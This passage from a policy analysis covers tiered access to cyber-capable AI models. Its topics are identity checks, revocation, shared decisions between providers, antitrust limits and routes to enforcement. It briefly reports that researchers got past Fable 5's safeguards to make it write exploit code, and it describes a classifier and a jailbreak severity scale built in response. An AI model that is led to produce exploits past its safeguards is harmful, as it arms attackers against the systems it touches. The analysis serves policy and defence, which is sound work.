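The threshold should rise as open-weight models improve. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks has a moving baseline of this kind, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

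Requiring "a government ID and a selfie" to verify identity is too vague, because verification products differ widely in how many fakes they accept. The standard should set maximum error rates, as NIST does, and provide an alternative for people who can't complete the usual check.

The standard should specify what evidence of legitimate work has to prove, namely that the applicant does this work and that the target's owner allows it. Reviewers could then accept equivalent documents. Anthropic already does this to some extent by letting an in-house red team show a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor assesses a company's security controls over a period, instead of an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

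The standard should also limit approval to a specific part of the customer's account. Amazon, OpenAI and Google already offer controls by account, project or role, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). The hospital could therefore give its red team offensive tools without giving them to the billing department.

### What should happen after approval?

A rule on records could, for example, require providers to be able to trace a flagged request to one person and have an employee read it, but let them choose how. Records stored in the customer's own cloud could meet this rule if the provider's reviewers had access to them. The standard would also need a minimum storage period, because a clinic may not discover an attack for weeks.

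Hurel and colleagues warn about access that outlasts its authorized period. They recommend credentials that expire automatically, searches for dormant accounts, and a set procedure for ending access. A cyber approval could expire after a year, or earlier if the firm changes owners. Carter and Butchello suggest additional verification for unusually heavy users of a biological tool.

Rules on revocation should cover how much access is revoked and why. If a thief steals one API key, the provider should be able to disable that key without cutting off the whole hospital. The reason matters most when providers notify each other. When some Blue users lost access because of a fault in OpenAI's verification process, a notice that gave no reason would have left other providers unable to tell them apart from Mara. A notice should therefore include the reason and whether a reviewer has confirmed any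 misuse. The sender should have to correct the notice after a successful appeal.

Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, which helps those who have found better evidence. But it doesn't promise on its program page that a second person will review the original decision. A standard could require an explanation, a different reviewer and a deadline. Delays can hurt applicants. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that access to models has become a competitive advantage for security firms.

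Finally, an auditor would have to test the provider's checks as well as read its rules. She could submit forged applications, review a sample of refusals, and time how long the provider takes to disable a revoked account. Other providers should be able to rely on her findings. The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found, plans to develop specifications for such reusable evidence, but OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* doesn't mention customer verification as one of its subjects.

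### Why can't providers simply match their tiers?

Even within one company, customers can't infer from a tier's name how much help they will get. In OpenAI's August test of advanced offensive requests, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, though both were in the Daybreak Red tier. Daybreak Blue loosens safeguards on some models and not others, so if Anthropic treated it as equivalent to one of its own tiers, it would have to reconsider that decision at each new release.

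A model that refuses less isn't always more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on a standard test of developing a difficult browser exploit. It also did better at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. To compare tiers, providers would need to measure both how often a model agrees to a task and how often it succeeds.

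Approvals also come with conditions that another provider can't easily copy. OpenAI limits Daybreak to the organization, workspace and API project named in the approval, and Anthropic ties its higher tiers to a named team. Anthropic doesn't transfer its own approvals between a customer's organizations, so it would have little reason to accept OpenAI's approval as a whole.

It could more reasonably accept some of the facts behind that approval. Suppose OpenAI has admitted the hospital's red team to Daybreak Red. Anthropic could accept OpenAI's finding that the hospital exists, that the team's leader represents it, and that the team has done this work before. Anthropic would still decide which models and safeguards the team gets. The two companies would also have to agree who is liable if OpenAI's finding is wrong.

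### How much would a shared decision help?

Suppose five providers offer similar offensive tools, and a malicious applicant has a 10% chance of getting past each provider's checks. If the results are independent, the chance that all five refuse her is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so she has a 41% chance of getting access from at least one. If the providers made one shared decision, her chance would be 10%.

Suppose five providers each independently refuse 5% of legitimate applicants by mistake. The chance that all five refuse the same legitimate applicant is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If they share one decision, the chance is 1 in 20.

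The table compares the options for people who apply to all five providers. Under its assumptions, a common floor cuts a malicious applicant's chance of approval at each provider from 10% to 2% without increasing wrongful refusals. Under mutual recognition, all five accept an approval from any one of them.

| Arrangement | Malicious applicant gets in somewhere | Average number of providers she can use | Honest applicant can't use any provider |
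|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | 41% | 0.5 | 3 in 10 million |
| Separate decisions with a common floor | 10% | 0.1 | 3 in 10 million |
| Mutual recognition of approvals | 41% | 2 | 3 in 10 million |
| One shared decision | 10% | 0.5 | 1 in 20 |

Mutual recognition is the riskiest option here, because an applicant who fools one provider gets access to all five. The common floor provides about the same protection as the shared decision, and an honest applicant can still try five providers. A joint body could also adopt the stricter checks, which would cut a malicious applicant's chance of approval to 2%, but 1 in 20 honest applicants would still be rejected with no other provider to try.

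The minimum requirements have to apply to every provider. If four providers each admit 2% of malicious applicants but a fifth admits half, a malicious applicant who tries all five has a 54% chance of being admitted by at least one.

Repeated applications can also cancel out the benefit of a shared decision. If the joint body let people reapply every seven days, as Anthropic does, a malicious applicant could make five attempts in four weeks. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, she would again have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. The body could require new evidence before each reapplication.

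In practice, the five results wouldn't be independent, because providers use the same vendors and accept the same evidence. Suppose 4% of honest applicants have documents that a shared vendor's software always rejects, and random errors bring each provider's refusal rate to 5%. About 4% of honest applicants would then fail at all five providers, instead of 3 in 10 million. The malicious applicant's chances would also be below 41% if she kept failing the same check. Providers that all rely on one vendor are already close to making a shared decision. A standard could reduce the harm to honest people by requiring a human review or a second vendor after a failed check.

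The 10% also doesn't describe Mara, whose documents are genuine, so separate providers would still need to tell each other about her ban.

In June 2026, something close to a shared decision determined who could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI, at the Trump administration's request, had limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approved. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government would let it release Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A security firm that the government wrongly left out might have been unable to use either model. OpenAI expected wider availability within weeks and argued that such government approval shouldn't become "the long-term default".

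### What do published proposals leave open?

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) is the most explicit proposal for common tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and lets anyone use models of limited ability anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability. Tier 3 covers the most capable systems and is open only to vetted organizations for vetted purposes.

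Toh and Jain rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating determines the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

For example, a teaching assistant might score 1 for capability, consequences and use, but 3 for autonomy if it could act for long periods without supervision. Its highest score would put it in tier 3. This rule stops a developer from avoiding controls by calling a powerful agent an educational tool.

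But the tiers classify systems, while a provider has to decide which customers can use a system for which tasks. Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Sol would probably both be in tier 3, whether a customer wanted to use them to write an email or attack a power grid. Read literally, the tier scheme would also require vetting for ordinary users of the best chatbots, who now often need only an email address or a phone number.

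Toh and Jain also provide a formula in which permitted access narrows as risk grows, but they don't assign it any values. They don't specify how accurate an identity check must be, what evidence an organization must provide, how it can appeal a decision, or whether one provider should accept another's approval. They want independent bodies to publish the criteria and the evidence required for each tier, so most of the standard's content remains to be written.

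*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) focuses more on the customer. Under its process, a developer considers how securely a defender could use a model and how much other people depend on that defender. A hospital might rank high on importance but low on security skill. One of the paper's sample schemes would suit it well, because the model's operator tests other organizations' systems for them and gives very few users direct access. Another would give many independent security researchers, possibly including Jonas, monitored access to tools such as exploit generation. But the process is flexible guidance for developers designing their own programs, so two developers could follow it and still reach different decisions about the same hospital.

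Hurel and colleagues also want common access levels, but theirs describe how much of a model an outside evaluator can examine or change. Mara, Jonas and the hospital only send requests and receive answers, so these levels wouldn't distinguish between them. Carter and Butchello come closest to a usable standard because they match each risk level with specific checks, but their proposal covers only biological tools and is only guidance.

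### A specimen entry for a cyber tier

This entry sets a common floor for offensive testing and lets each provider make its own decisions. The time limits are only examples. Mara's firm could qualify, but the other providers would receive the firm's name once a reviewer confirmed the attack on the clinic.

| Part of the standard | Minimum rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted work | Penetration testing and exploit development on systems whose owner has agreed |
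| Trigger | In an agreed test, the model does this work better than open-weight models |
| Applicants | Organizations; providers may also admit individuals |
| Identity | Document and face checks within NIST's error limits, with a human alternative; proof of who controls the organization |
| Evidence | One independently checkable proof of past testing, plus the owner's permission or the rules of a bug bounty program |
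| Account security | Phishing-resistant login, API credentials that expire within seven days, access for named users in one project |
| Records | Requests traceable to one user; flagged requests available to human reviewers for 90 days |
| New checks | Every 12 months and after a change of owner or team leader |
| Revocation | Within one hour of confirmed misuse, with the reason on record |
| Notice | The organization's name and the reason, sent to other providers within 24 hours of confirmed serious misuse; a correction after a successful appeal |
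| Refusals and appeals | A written explanation; a decision by a different reviewer within 14 days; new evidence for a new application |
| Audit | Every year, with forged test applications and a sample of refusals |
| Recognition | Other providers may reuse verified facts for up to 12 months but must make their own access decisions |

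## Who could set and enforce a common standard?

A rule that providers must cut off a misused account within an hour achieves little until someone adopts it, checks that providers follow it, and penalizes those that don't. Providers could do this among themselves or leave it to an industry-funded body, the government, or the insurers and large customers they depend on.

### What current laws and proposals require

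*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, does not direct AI providers to verify their customers' identity. The closest provision covers "trusted partners", organizations that get early access to a powerful model. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before these partners get it, and can choose the partners together with officials.

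The order sets no criteria for choosing partners, though it asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models where appropriate. It also states that this part cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory license to release AI models.

The criteria may be in the framework, which officials finished in early August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the framework was expected to cover which partners get early access. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House isn't making it public and that it applies only to closed models. This means that a hospital the government leaves out can't read the rules, and that developers don't have to follow them for models whose weights they publish.

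OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law on the same date as the order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reviews the blueprint provision by provision. OpenAI wants companies to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and pay for annual independent audits. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. Neither the company duties nor the plan for CAISI includes verifying customers' identities. Companies would have to adopt "appropriate safeguards" but could decide for themselves whether those included ID checks.

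According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California's SB 53 also relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore write different customer checks into their frameworks. California's fines would enforce each company's own promises but would not make the companies adopt the same checks.

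Another California bill, SB 813, could do more to standardize customer checks across providers. The version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let the state's attorney general authorize private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits. Such a body could make customer checks a condition of certification.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists limiting API access to "vetted users" as one example of a safety measure. Providers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but they may choose other measures from the list, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with the Act, and the European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

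In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits. If a company counted customer checks among its controls, its auditor could test them.

### How Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Ten days after the order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models.

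On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, required a license before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* adds that this included the company's own foreign employees and that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the restriction didn't apply to US citizens or lawful residents. If Ines is American, she could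 have kept using Fable 5, but a visiting researcher from Malawi in the same lab would have needed a license.

Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

A quick ID check would not have solved the problem. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* points out that driver's licenses in most US states don't show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned business customers that the restriction could also cover requests made to the model through other software. If Northgate's tool had run on Fable 5, someone would have had to establish the nationality of each of its 5,000 subscribers.

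Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. It reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. These were the company's own tests, but if they are right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers.

The government restored access in two steps. On June 26, it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a list of organizations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

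By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Under the conditions in Lutnick's letter, quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity.

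Neither these conditions nor Anthropic's published commitments to the government include an identity check. The shutdown was prompted by foreign access, but verifying users' nationality was not part of what ended it. Techzine's guess that Anthropic's new ID checks might help bring the models back therefore looks wrong. Gizmodo reported that the company had planned the checks before the ban and that an Anthropic engineer called them unrelated to it. But access did depend on who the customer was during the four days when only listed organizations could use Mythos 5, and the government had the final say.

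The government's power to do this is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely isn't an export. The cloud access bill that Congress hasn't passed also suggests that the department lacked this power. Commerce could answer that foreign companies can copy a model by collecting its answers. But Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse engineering a compiled program, which skilled people can also do, and the rules on access by foreigners inside the country expressly exclude compiled programs.

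An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control agency, told a House committee that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the letter because the law didn't require it (S&P Global, 2026). He added that AI companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path.

### Four routes to a standard

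The June letter took effect within hours but gave Anthropic's customers no criteria to meet and no obvious place to appeal. Other ways of enforcing a standard are slower or weaker, but some would treat customers better:

| Route | Reach | Speed | Enforcement | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among companies | Members only | Weeks or months | Bad publicity, expulsion | Mostly to other members; courts can apply competition law |
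| Industry-funded body under public oversight | Every provider, if the law requires membership | Probably years | Audits, fines, expulsion | Published rules; appeals to a regulator and the courts |
| Government conditions | Providers within the government's jurisdiction | Hours by letter, years by statute | Fines, denied licenses, forced withdrawal | Weak for private letters, stronger for published law |
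| Insurers and large buyers | Providers that need their cover or business | As contracts come up for renewal | Higher premiums, lost sales | Little for a refused customer |

Companies can move quickly when they want the same thing. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It proposed four measures: how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The same companies could draft minimum customer checks. But the most they could do to a member that ignored the checks is expel it, and Mara could still look for a provider outside the group.

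Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI in July 2026. Finance already has a body of this kind, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers and is funded by their fees. FINRA has its own know-your-customer rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can review its penalties. Federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public. An AI body could have similar power only if Congress made membership compulsory.

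Public oversight of FINRA also matters to the companies it regulates. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. If an AI body could ban a provider from selling its models, that provider would also want a public agency to review the decision before it took effect.

Khan raises two problems with private auditors. The company pays the auditor that judges it, and few people outside the AI companies are qualified to audit frontier models. Because the United States has only about five frontier developers, she thinks the government might do the work faster and more independently. The shortage of qualified auditors should matter less for customer checks, because testing laboratories already measure how many fake IDs an identity-checking product accepts, without needing to understand the AI model.

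A government can attach conditions to licenses, contracts or the release of a model, but it can also use that power to favor its allies. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which the administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. The left-leaning think tank has no evidence that this happened, but without published criteria, outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

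Cloud platforms could enforce a common standard through their contracts, as card networks do. Visa and Mastercard require shops that accept their cards to follow a common security standard, which the networks wrote themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could require minimum customer checks from every developer whose models they sell. Google would then be setting terms for Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini.

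Other buyers have less reason to ask. A hospital wants a provider to protect the hospital's own account, but gains very little by making its purchase depend on how the provider checks Mara. The insurer that pays for the clinic's losses cares more about that check, but has no contract with the provider that helped her.

The provider's own insurer can use its contract to charge more for weak checks. Suppose strict checks cost the provider $3 million a year and reduce its expected legal claims by $1 million. The insurer could then cut the premium by about $1 million, leaving the provider about $2 million worse off. Insurance will therefore do little to strengthen customer checks until courts or legislators make providers pay for more of the harm that weak checks allow.

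### What competition law allows

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, so competition law limits what they can agree on. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If both companies agreed to require ID and a phishing-resistant login for offensive tools, they would still compete for everyone who meets those conditions. A court would probably weigh the agreement's safety benefits against any harm to competition.

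If the two providers agree that neither will serve Mara, they no longer compete for her business. That agreement is a group boycott, and courts condemn some boycotts without weighing the benefits. Courts are more likely to do so when the companies involved dominate the market or control something others need to compete. A few providers that together offer all the best cyber models could fit that description.

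Good intentions aren't enough to justify a boycott. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers agreed not to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. The US Supreme Court ruled against them and held that the boycott would be unlawful even if the copying was illegal. Providers that jointly punish hackers could face the same objection.

A joint body that excluded Mara would also need to tell her the charges against her and let her answer them. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange made its members cut their direct wire connections to a securities dealer in Texas and wouldn't tell him why. He won in the Supreme Court because the exchange had given him no notice of the charges and no chance to answer them.

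Companies have more freedom to share information. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers had warned each other about builders who abused fixed-price contracts and customers who paid late. The Supreme Court found no violation, partly because the companies hadn't agreed on how to treat those customers. OpenAI could therefore tell Anthropic why it banned Mara's firm, as long as Anthropic stays free to accept the firm. If Anthropic then refuses it, Anthropic should record its own reasons, because identical refusals by several providers might look like a secret agreement.

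Companies can break antitrust law by using even a common minimum standard against rivals. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to protect them from an antitrust claim. Large AI providers could similarly shut out small developers by requiring a verification service that small developers can't afford. They could avoid this by setting a maximum error rate and letting each company choose its vendor.

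The EU has similar rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a standard normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone affected can help write it, the process is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and everyone can use it on fair terms. A binding minimum standard fails the third condition, so the providers that adopt it would have to show that its benefits justify the restriction.

Providers can reduce the remaining antitrust risk by having an independent body write the criteria, keeping prices and sales plans out of their meetings, and letting each company make its own decision about every customer. They can also ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, though the letter doesn't stop a customer from suing.

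The antitrust protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act covers exchanges about cyber threats, not a general agreement on customer checks. Support from a state government may not protect such an agreement either. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board run mostly by dentists had told other businesses to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court denied the board immunity because the state didn't actively supervise it. If California let AI companies control a certification body, the state would have to supervise that body's decisions to protect the companies from antitrust claims.

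### Should verification be mandatory?

People who favor binding rules worry that some providers won't join a voluntary scheme. OpenAI argues in its blueprint that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments". Anthropic wrote after the shutdown that rules for frontier AI "should be codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". The same argument applies to compulsory ID checks, though neither company was asking for them. A statute could bind providers that won't join voluntarily and give customers who are refused access a right to appeal. The Center for American Progress wants any government restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

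The best objection to a legislated standard is that legislators would have to define which customers and which work need a check. Khan points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents count. Defining "offensive cyber work" could take as long. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, but Khan warns that if Congress canceled the state laws before the federal system worked, providers might have no enforceable rules for several years.

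The Trump administration defends voluntary rules by arguing that the United States leads in AI because it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", in the words of the June order. Kessler told Congress that he doesn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Voluntary rules also make customer checks easier to update. If forgers learn to beat a selfie test, a company can replace it the same week, while a regulator might need a year to change the rule.

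Critics reply that the current system isn't really voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned in June that the order's "trusted partners" tier and early reviews could become something companies feel they have to accept. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown, it gave officials the names of customers and got feedback on them. If officials rejected a security firm this way, the firm would have no published rule to cite, so it could face the burden of a mandatory system without the legal protection.

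A third group, which includes the Cato Institute, would limit verification to a few cases, such as early access, where the lab has good reason to know exactly who is using the model. Everyone else would keep their privacy.

But early access doesn't last long. The government approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 12 days after the limited preview began. A rule that covered only the preview would have ended then, although the company still needed to decide who could use the model's cyber capabilities with looser safeguards. Tying verification to the restricted tier would keep the check in place as long as the tier exists, without applying it to ordinary accounts.

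Even a narrow rule must specify who chooses the customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the June restrictions that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers". A law could meet this objection by setting minimum checks and letting the provider decide which customers to accept. The provider could then admit a firm that officials distrust, and the government could intervene only after showing that the provider had broken a published rule.
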